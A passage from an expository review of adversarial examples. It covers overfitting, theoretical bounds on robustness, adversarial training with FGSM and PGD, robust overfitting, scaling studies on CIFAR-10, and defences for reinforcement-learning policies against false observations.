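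On all 1,271,167 training images, the test rejected with 99.9994% confidence the hypothesis that VGG16 was independent of its training data. On the test images, the p-value was 0.96, which is no evidence of dependence. For ResNet-50, averaging over 120 separately trained copies gave a p-value of 1.

The test therefore suggests that a model can be vulnerable without being overfitted to its test set. This negative result is weaker than the positive one, because the test also failed to detect a known dependence when the researchers ran it on samples of training images about as large as the test set. With milder shifts, it missed the dependence even on the full training set. The researchers offer other reasons to believe the negative result, such as the difficulty of overfitting a large test set by hand and the small number of designs that anyone had tried on ImageNet.

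The positive result confirms that VGG16 overfitted its training images, but not that overfitting made it vulnerable to adversarial examples. Showing that requires a theoretical link between overfitting and vulnerability.

### Why robust accuracy takes more data

One possible connection between adversarial examples and overfitting is that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for accuracy under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this happens in a simple task with two classes, +1 and −1, and d inputs. Examples of class +1 scatter around a point θ, and examples of class −1 scatter around −θ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The scatter comes from independent Gaussian noise in each input, with standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small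 constant.

One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner takes an example x with label y and uses yx, a noisy copy of θ, as the weights. The score of a new example is the dot product of two noisy copies of θ. Their common part contributes θ·θ = d, and the noise contributes random terms of typical size σ√d = c·d^(3/4) and σ²√d = c²·d. For small c, the common part is larger than the noise terms, and by the theorem the error rate is at most 1%. Each weight is very inaccurate, with noise of size c·d^(1/4) on a true value of about 1, but these errors mostly cancel in the score.

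An attacker can stop them from cancelling. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, a budget of ε lowers the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here the sum is of order dσ, so the attack overwhelms the common part d once ε is well above 1/σ. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to σ/√n. The attack then takes away about εdσ/√n, which is less than d when n is greater than ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples has to be of order

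ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ε up to 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, photographs with 150,528 inputs require about seven times as many examples as CIFAR-10 images with 3,072.

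The proof of the lower bound constructs the attack. After n examples, the best guess of θ is a vector z. The attacker subtracts z from new examples of class +1 and adds it to new examples of class −1. Judging from the training data, both classes now centre on zero, so no classifier trained on them can separate the classes. When n is small, the entries of z are small enough to fit within the perturbation budget. The same two perturbations work against every classifier trained on that sample, which is a simple form of transfer.

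The classifier trained on one example is almost always right on new examples, so it isn't overfitted in the classical sense. It also withstands the attack on its training example, whose score is about σ²d. It fails only on new examples under attack, which is a generalisation gap in robust accuracy that tests on unaltered inputs cannot detect.

Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap in real networks. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images, although its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

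The theorem depends on the assumption that the data are Gaussian with equal noise in every direction, which photographs do not satisfy. In a second task from the same work, each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, even under attack. A linear classifier without rounding still needs about √d examples. On MNIST, where the images are nearly black and white, adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

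The extra examples needed in the Gaussian task do not have to be labelled. According to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), a single labelled example is enough if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. The learner can use the unlabelled examples to find the line on which the two groups lie, and the labelled one to tell which group is at which end.

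More data solves the problem here because the best classifier for this task is robust, but in the Gaussian task that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, the best ordinary classifier is vulnerable even with unlimited data. Experiments are needed to determine which task is more like classifying photographs. The gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that a lack of data is at least part of the problem for adversarially trained networks. We can infer little from it about ordinary training, where networks are vulnerable even on their training images.

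### When fitting noise does harm

All the labels in Schmidt and colleagues' tasks are correct. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem covers incorrect labels, but it requires mislabelled examples close to ordinary ones. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows how memorised noise can harm robustness even without mislabelled examples nearby.

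Their learner predicts a number y = x·θ + noise from an input x. Because x has more coordinates than there are training examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, including the noise. The learner uses the shortest of these, θ̂. Earlier work had shown when fitting the noise is benign, meaning that the error on new data still shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. Roughly, a few directions in which the data vary a lot must carry most of the signal, and the data must vary only a little in a very large number of other directions.

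An attacker who can move x by a Euclidean distance α changes the prediction by up to α‖θ̂‖. The expected squared error under attack is therefore at least

α²‖θ̂‖² + the ordinary error,

and at most twice that. Robustness comes down to the length of θ̂.

A simplified example shows how the length of the weight vector can grow with little effect on ordinary test error. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise of variance 1, and 100,000 directions that carry no signal and have a variance of 0.0001 each. In these directions, each example has a squared length of about 10, and any two examples are almost at right angles. The learner can fit the noise in one example by adding a multiple of that example's components in these directions to the weights, which hardly affects its predictions for the others. Each addition has a squared length of about 1/10, so all 1,000 together have a squared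 length of about 100. On a new example, which is almost at right angles to all the old ones, they cause a squared error of only about 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the input in the direction of their sum and shift the prediction by 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is a squared error of 1.

Hao and Zhang prove that if the noise is above a certain level, the ordinary error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, while the error under attack goes to infinity for any fixed attack budget. This happens even though the true rule θ is robust. With no noise, the fitted weights are a projection of θ and cannot be longer than θ, so the harm comes from fitting the noise and not from the number of inputs.

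One remedy is ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors. Hao and Zhang proved that any ridge penalty that keeps the error under attack bounded makes the ordinary error larger than the unpenalised one by an ever-growing factor, though the ordinary error may still shrink to zero more slowly. The proof assumes further conditions, including that the signal does not fade too quickly across directions.

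### When fitting noise is harmless

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied a linear classifier trained adversarially on two classes centred on μ and −μ, where a small share η of the labels is wrong. They proved that even after fitting the wrong labels, the classifier can have an error rate close to η on new data, with or without an attack. No classifier could do much better, because the same share of the new labels is wrong.

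They checked this in a simulation with 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled. The classifier fitted every training label. When the length of μ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, both error rates fell steadily towards 10% as the number of inputs d grew. When the length was d^0.2, the classes were too close together, and the error rates fell and then rose.

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different things.

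| | Hao and Zhang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a number | Choose between two classes |
| Training | Ordinary, or with a ridge penalty | Adversarial |
| Noise | Above a minimum level | Below a maximum level |
| Variation in the data | Very small in most directions | Total variance grows in proportion to d |
| Attack budget | Any fixed size | Small compared with the distance between the classes |
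| Number of inputs | Many more than the examples | At least about the square of the number of examples |

Hao and Zhang consider the noise level the crucial difference. The scale of the data probably matters too, perhaps more than the training method. If the training budget in Chen and colleagues' bounds is set to zero, which is ordinary training, the classifier should still resist small Euclidean attacks, because the distance between the classes in the direction it uses keeps growing with d while the attack budget stays fixed. In Hao and Zhang's data, the noise ends up in directions where the data hardly vary, so a small step in those directions is large compared with the variation in the training data.

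Chen and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Sanyal and colleagues' theorem either. With so many input variables, the training examples lie far apart from each other and from any new example, so an attacker limited to small perturbations can't move a new example as far as a mislabelled one.

Neither set of assumptions fits the usual image data. Both require more inputs than training examples, but MNIST has 784 inputs and 60,000 training images, and the VGG16 network above had about 150,000 inputs and 1.27 million images. To satisfy Chen and colleagues' condition, MNIST images would need billions of pixels. Hao and Zhang extend their own result to two-layer networks, but only to ones so wide that their weights barely change during training, and they still require more inputs than examples. Chen and colleagues saw similar trends in small two-layer networks on simulated data and left the theory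 for networks to future work. The theorems show that memorised noise can ruin robustness or leave it intact, but not which happens in a photograph classifier. The label-noise experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adversarial error rose sharply, are better evidence on that question.

### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Perhaps a network could fit noise and stay robust if it were big enough. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how big it would have to be. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the output per unit of Euclidean change in the input. Suppose that a model with p weights learns from n examples with d inputs each, and that it fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, with high probability, L is at least of the order of

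√(nd/p),

multiplied by a factor that depends on how much of the noise the model has fitted.

About n weights are normally enough to fit n numbers, but with p = n the bound on L is √d, or 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. Lowering the bound to about 1 takes nd weights, d times as many. The bound is nearly the best possible, since a model that places a smooth bump on every training example fits the data with n(d + 1) stored numbers.

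The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It implies that a smooth function takes almost the same value nearly everywhere. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a value more than t away from the average is at most 2exp(−dt²/2cL²), where c depends on the distribution. If a function is fixed before n random labels of +1 and −1 are drawn, it has to reach both values many times to fit them, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

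Besides isoperimetry, the theorem assumes that the labels contain real noise and that the weights are not astronomically large, which is normally true of trained networks. Whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry is unknown, although the theorem also covers mixtures of distributions that do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains a weaker bound of √(n/p), which leaves open the possibility that about n weights are enough. The original theorem concerns squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extends such laws to the common classification losses.

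Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. The law then implies that a network needs 1 to 10 million weights. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion weights, while existing robustly trained networks had at most about 1 billion. The agreement on MNIST is loose, and the experiments measured accuracy on new images under maximum-norm attacks, not the Lipschitz constant.

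A large L does not necessarily mean that a model is steep near ordinary images, because L is the steepest slope anywhere, including places where no image lies. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit noise while its average squared gradient is tiny. Under these assumptions, a model must be large to fit noise smoothly, but size alone is not enough. Hao and Zhang's linear learner has only as many weights as input dimensions, so p = d and the bound becomes √n, which fits their finding that the learner grows more vulnerable with more data. But their very wide two-layer networks are also vulnerable, even though they have more than nd weights. The bound does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

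### Arguments from dimension

The claim that high-dimensional classifiers must have adversarial examples also rests on isoperimetry. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues devised a task with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The task has a perfect classifier, which measures the distance from the centre, puts the boundary at 1.15, and withstands any change smaller than 0.15.

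Suppose instead that a trained network misclassifies a small part of the inner sphere. Of all regions with a given share of the surface, a round cap has the fewest points close to it, so it is the best case for the network. But in high dimensions, nearly the whole surface lies close to any equator. In 500 dimensions, the edge of a cap that holds 1% of the surface is only about 0.10 from the equator, so at least half of all points are within about 0.10 of an error. At an error rate of one in a million, that distance is 0.21, whereas two random points are about 1.41 apart. For a given error rate, the distance to an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. An error rate too low to show up in a normal test can therefore leave most points open to attack.

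The argument shows that if a model makes even rare errors, there will be errors nearby, but it doesn't prove that a model must make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after training on a modest amount of data, makes almost no mistakes on the spheres, even under attack. Points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and points on the outer one about 1.84. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. Standard networks, by contrast, are extremely hard to train robustly on this task when the dimension is high. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the choice of network causes this difficulty, because the task has only one unknown, the radius.

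Photographs are not spread evenly over spheres, but adding Gaussian noise to an image creates a distribution with the right properties. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the corresponding inequality, in which a flat boundary replaces the cap as the most favourable case. If a network errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, then at least half of the copies are within 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 of an error. The noise itself moves a photograph with 150,528 values by about 39. This result holds for real networks and real photographs, but only for the noisy copies, not the clean original. Random noise and deliberate attacks, which Kos and Song compared on a Pong policy, are related tests because a model that sometimes fails in Gaussian noise must have adversarial examples near most of its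 noisy inputs.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a broader result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) for images in a cube, where every pixel lies between 0 and 1. If no class is too concentrated in a small part of the cube, then for any classifier, most images have an adversarial example at a Euclidean distance that is small compared with the norm of a typical image. For the maximum norm, the bound becomes uninformative in high dimensions, so it can't explain the success of FGSM with a budget of 0.007. Real images probably also violate the concentration condition, since Salvatore and colleagues found that images of one class occupy very few dimensions.

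Other results of this kind apply to points spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises them as showing that if such a space is divided into a few regions of reasonable size, most points are close to a different region. The correct labels also divide the space into regions, so if photographs were spread like this, most pictures of cats would be a tiny change away from a picture that really shows something else. That change would not be adversarial, because the correct label would change too.

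Schmidt and colleagues raise a related objection to bounds that hold for every classifier. Such bounds must also hold for human vision, yet people easily recognise the images that fool networks, so the bounds cannot explain why networks fail on these images and people do not. This doesn't prove that people have no adversarial examples of their own, because nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system to look for them. But people's correct answers show that errors on those particular images are avoidable, however many dimensions the images have.

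## Experiments that train for robustness

Experiments with robust training test whether networks can learn to avoid errors on adversarial images. The most direct approach is adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. These experiments also show what happens to overfitting as networks become less vulnerable to attack.

### Training on one-step attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their L-BFGS search was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM is fast enough that Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial examples throughout training, always against the current weights. They minimised

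αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ), y),

with α = 0.5, which gives ordinary and attacked images equal weight.

Logistic regression shows what the second term does. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = y(w·x + b) is the margin by which the model is right. The best attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss on the attacked image is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

This resembles L1 regularisation, a common remedy for overfitting that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But the adversarial penalty fades as the model becomes more confident, while the L1 penalty does not. If ε‖w‖₁ = 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 on an image with a margin of 1, but by only about 0.0003 on an image with a margin of 10. In practice, a maxout network with an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on its first layer got stuck at over 5% training error on MNIST. Smaller coefficients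 brought no benefit, whereas adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25.

Adversarial training lowered the error of a maxout network on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but adversarial training reduced this to an average of 0.78% over five runs. The error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

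Adversarial training reduces ordinary overfitting, but this overfitting was a much smaller problem than the vulnerability to attack. The larger network's ordinary error fell by less than half a percentage point, while its error under attack fell by more than 70 points.

Random noise of the same size gave hardly any protection. A network trained with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. The dot product of such noise with the gradient is zero on average, so most noisy images are no harder than the originals, while adversarial training selects the rare hard ones.

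When the researchers trained the larger network, its error on unaltered validation images stayed flat, but its error on attacked ones did not. They therefore used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training.

### Why one-step training gave false security

The 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM, and a stronger attack may succeed more often. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal without reference to any particular attack:

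min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most, and in the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it.

FGSM solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear, so a network can do well on FGSM examples while the loss remains high elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that this happens at large budgets, where the network overfitted to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces. The network then did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to the iterative attack PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, and training on FGSM is reasonable.

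Testing with FGSM alone is also unreliable. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could achieve that accuracy.

PGD solves the inner problem better, but it could still miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues took images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many distinct points, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, yet the final losses were almost the same and none was unusually high. They concluded that no attack based only on gradients is likely to do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. They also found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image. Under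 a linear approximation at that image, these perturbations would lower the loss, so the approximation cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained networks by attacking each training image with projected gradient descent (PGD), then updating the weights using the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

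"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that an adversarially trained MNIST network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, with ε = 0.3. An ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

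Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn MNIST with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that a simple boundary may separate the training points but cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. Separating whole boxes takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

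### Robust overfitting

Practitioners usually run ordinary training for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing the same in adversarial training is seriously harmful.

Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. As usual, they made the updates ten times smaller at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting. The table gives error rates on test images when the error under attack was lowest and at the end of training. The attack budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the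 other datasets.

| Data set | Under attack, lowest | Under attack, end | Unaltered, at the lowest point | Unaltered, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three data sets, the error on unaltered images fell slightly while the error under attack rose by 7 to 8 points. Someone checking only unaltered test images would have seen no reason to stop training. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from training published networks for longer and the error rates fluctuated widely.

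The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held 1,000 CIFAR-10 images back from training, tracked the network's error on attacked versions of them, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. A ResNet-18 chosen this way misclassified 46.9% of attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the best version in the whole run.

Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping can match nearly all the recent gains from newer algorithms. TRADES, a training method that balances the errors on ordinary and attacked images, had a reported error of 43.4% under attack, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack.

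None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better than early stopping. At the end of training, the ResNet-18's error under attack was 53.0% and 55.2% with the two standard weight penalties, 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and labels. Reducing the size of the updates more gradually didn't prevent robust overfitting either. Wider networks had lower errors under attack, both at their best and at the end of training, but their errors still rose between those two points.

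Overfitting to an attack is different from robust overfitting. In "catastrophic overfitting", a network trained on FGSM examples learns to resist FGSM but fails against PGD, even on its own training images, so running PGD on those images can detect the problem. Robust overfitting occurs with the same attack in training and testing, and shows up only on new images. A network can have one without the other. When Rice and colleagues adjusted FGSM training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the network's error under attack still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

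A shortage of training images is the most obvious explanation of robust overfitting, given the theory that robust accuracy requires more data than ordinary accuracy. An experiment by Rice and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier, the error under attack no longer rose severely late in training. It fluctuated a lot but fell as low as 40.2%, making this the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

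### More data and larger networks

If data are the problem, generated images may help. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much robustness depends on the number of training images, their quality and the size of the network. They used image generators trained to imitate CIFAR-10 to build training sets of 5 to 100 million images. They then adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on these sets. For these measurements, each network normally trained on each image only once, so it had little chance to memorise any.

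They fitted the loss on test images with the formula

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are positive constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so poor images limit what a larger data set can achieve.

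According to the fit, when the images are good, extra computing power is best used to enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate. The previous record holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and raised accuracy under attack from 70.7% to 71.6%. The table compares their best network, which was much larger, with the earlier CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255.

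| Network | Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 50,000 real | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Rice and colleagues, stopped early | 50,000 real | 86.1% | 56.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best | 300 million generated, plus the real ones | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack, which tends to cause slightly more errors than PGD alone, so the difference in attacks makes the improvement look smaller, if anything. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%.

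More data and larger networks close a good part of the gap, but they require an enormous amount of computation. By the fitted formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. This forecast extends far beyond the measurements and assumes that training methods don't improve.

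### Images that no longer match their labels

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these images, and the team members then labelled the originals.

The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the limit from the formula. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because hardly anyone could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look convincingly like something else.

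An invalid image is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, because the correct answer has changed. The budget of 8/255 was too large for those images. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Invalid images account for about 28% of the network's failures, but a gap of 17 points between the network and people remains without them. The human figures are rough because they depend on three people who all worked on the project.

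Attacks on ordinary networks probably produce fewer images that also mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on other networks did. A robust network is hard to fool with a faint pattern, so the attack has to change what the picture shows.

Invalid images might also contribute to robust overfitting. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can create such images. Adversarial training then teaches the network what is in effect a wrong label, such as "horse" for a picture of a deer. Hao and Zhang's theory shows that memorised noise can ruin robustness while ordinary error keeps falling, and Rice and colleagues' curves show this pattern on three of the four data sets. The resemblance is only suggestive. A better test would be to remove the invalid images from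 training and see whether the late rise in robust error shrinks.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier must be less accurate on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network classified unaltered CIFAR-10 images with 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

The argument that robust classifiers must lose some accuracy is that some useful features are fragile. In Ilyas and colleagues' two-input example, the classifier that gave up the fragile input was more robust but less accurate on unaltered data. More data could not recover the lost accuracy, because the fragile input carries information about the label. If photographs contain similar patterns, a robust classifier cannot use them.

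The loss of accuracy on unaltered images from adversarial training varies widely between experiments, which is the main evidence that it isn't fixed. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained networks were more accurate on unaltered digits than their ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against a stronger attack, lost only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 93.7% on unaltered images, recovering most of the loss in the 2017 experiment. Part of the original loss must therefore have come from too little data or too small a network. Some loss probably remains, though, because the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were by then close to 100% accurate. The proper comparison would be with an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same 300 million images.

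Late in training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' network gained half a point of accuracy on unaltered images and lost about 8 points under attack. This can also look like a trade-off, but the gain was too small for that to be a useful explanation of the loss. On ImageNet, a trade-off cannot explain the results, because error rose on both unaltered and attacked images.

### What robust training implies about the cause

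Adversarial training makes a network much harder to attack without replacing its nearly linear units, so those units don't make the vulnerability unavoidable, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. Unlike a shallow linear model, a sufficiently large network with a hidden layer can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different outputs. They attributed the vulnerability to ordinary training, which doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

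However, the success of adversarial training doesn't favour their explanation over the one based on non-robust features, since adversarial training should help if either is correct. Training against PGD penalises both steep responses to the input and reliance on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

An ordinary network fails under attack even on the images it trained on, so overfitting cannot be the main reason for its vulnerability. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, largely fixes the failure on training images. Most of the weakness that remains, as in Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, is a generalisation gap, so overfitting explains much of why the defence works so imperfectly.

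### Policies that receive false observations

An adversarially trained policy has to prepare for attacks whose consequences may appear many steps later. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formulated this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The new element is an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). For a fixed policy and adversary, the expected return V from state s satisfies

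V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false observation affects only the choice of action. The probability p of the next state and the reward R still depend on the true state.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that responds only to the current state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that a best policy of this kind need not exist when observations can be false. If an attacker can make two situations look alike, a policy that uses only the current observation must respond to both in the same way. Past observations may help to tell them apart, as they did in the small grid with traps.

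One family of defences adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The simplest version penalises the largest difference between what the policy does when shown the true state and what it does when shown any allowed false one. Another family trains the policy and a learned attacker in turn, each against the latest version of the other. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), training the attacker roughly doubles the computation, while the simple penalty treats each state separately and does not account for how errors add up.

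WocaR, a method from 2022, tries to take later consequences into account without training an attacker:

1. It calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the policy's output for all allowed observations. These limits show which actions an attacker could bring about.
2. It trains an extra network to estimate the return in the worst case. The target for this network is r + γ min Q(s′, â), where the minimum covers the actions â that an attacker could cause in the next state s′.
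3. It trains the policy to prefer actions with a high worst-case value.
4. It also penalises changes of behaviour under false observations, most heavily in states where a bad action would be disastrous.

If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the best action in the next state is worth 10, a DQN's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If an attacker could make the agent take an action worth only 4, the worst-case target would be 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The penalty in the fourth step is weighted by the gap between a state's normal value and the worst-case value of its worst action. A state worth 100 on an open road, where the worst action still leaves 95, gets a weight of 5. A state worth 100 on a narrow bridge, where the worst action leaves 10, gets a weight of 90. Lin and colleagues' attack was timed in a similar way, so the defence is strongest roughly where a well-timed attack would strike.

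Andam and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the extra network. It reweights runs of ordinary play by the ratio of each action's probability under a worst-case attack to its probability in ordinary play, multiplying these ratios along the run. If every ratio is 0.8, a run of 20 steps keeps about 1% of its original weight, so the estimate can become very noisy. They limit the noise by using short stretches of play and increasing the attack budget gradually.

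Andam and colleagues also found a weakness in how researchers test such defences. The training settings that produce the strongest learned attacker against one agent often produce a weak attacker against another. A test with few settings can therefore make an agent look robust when its attackers were badly tuned, just as a defence can appear to work against FGSM because that attack is weak. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200, and report that their own method was the most robust under this test.

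### How strong the training attacks should be

A policy also needs attacks of the right strength. If they are too weak, it learns nothing from them. If they are too strong, it may never earn a reward and so has nothing to learn from at all. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. In open country an agent can recover from badly corrupted observations, but the same corruption on the bridge makes the crossing almost impossible. They therefore vary the strength from state to state. An attack is acceptable if a policy adapted to it can still achieve

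Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst),

where Q_normal is the best return without an attack and Q_worst is the best return under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20, an α of 0.6 requires that 68 remain achievable. In practice the researchers cannot compute these best returns, so they train a network to estimate the return at each strength, using a slightly older copy of the policy.

Schott and colleagues fine-tuned an agent for HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots that Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked. Agents trained with attacks of one fixed strength resisted attacks of about that strength but did worse against considerably stronger ones and, more surprisingly, against considerably weaker ones. Drawing the strength at random made agents robust over a wider range. Agents trained with the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still, both at every strength tested and without any attack.

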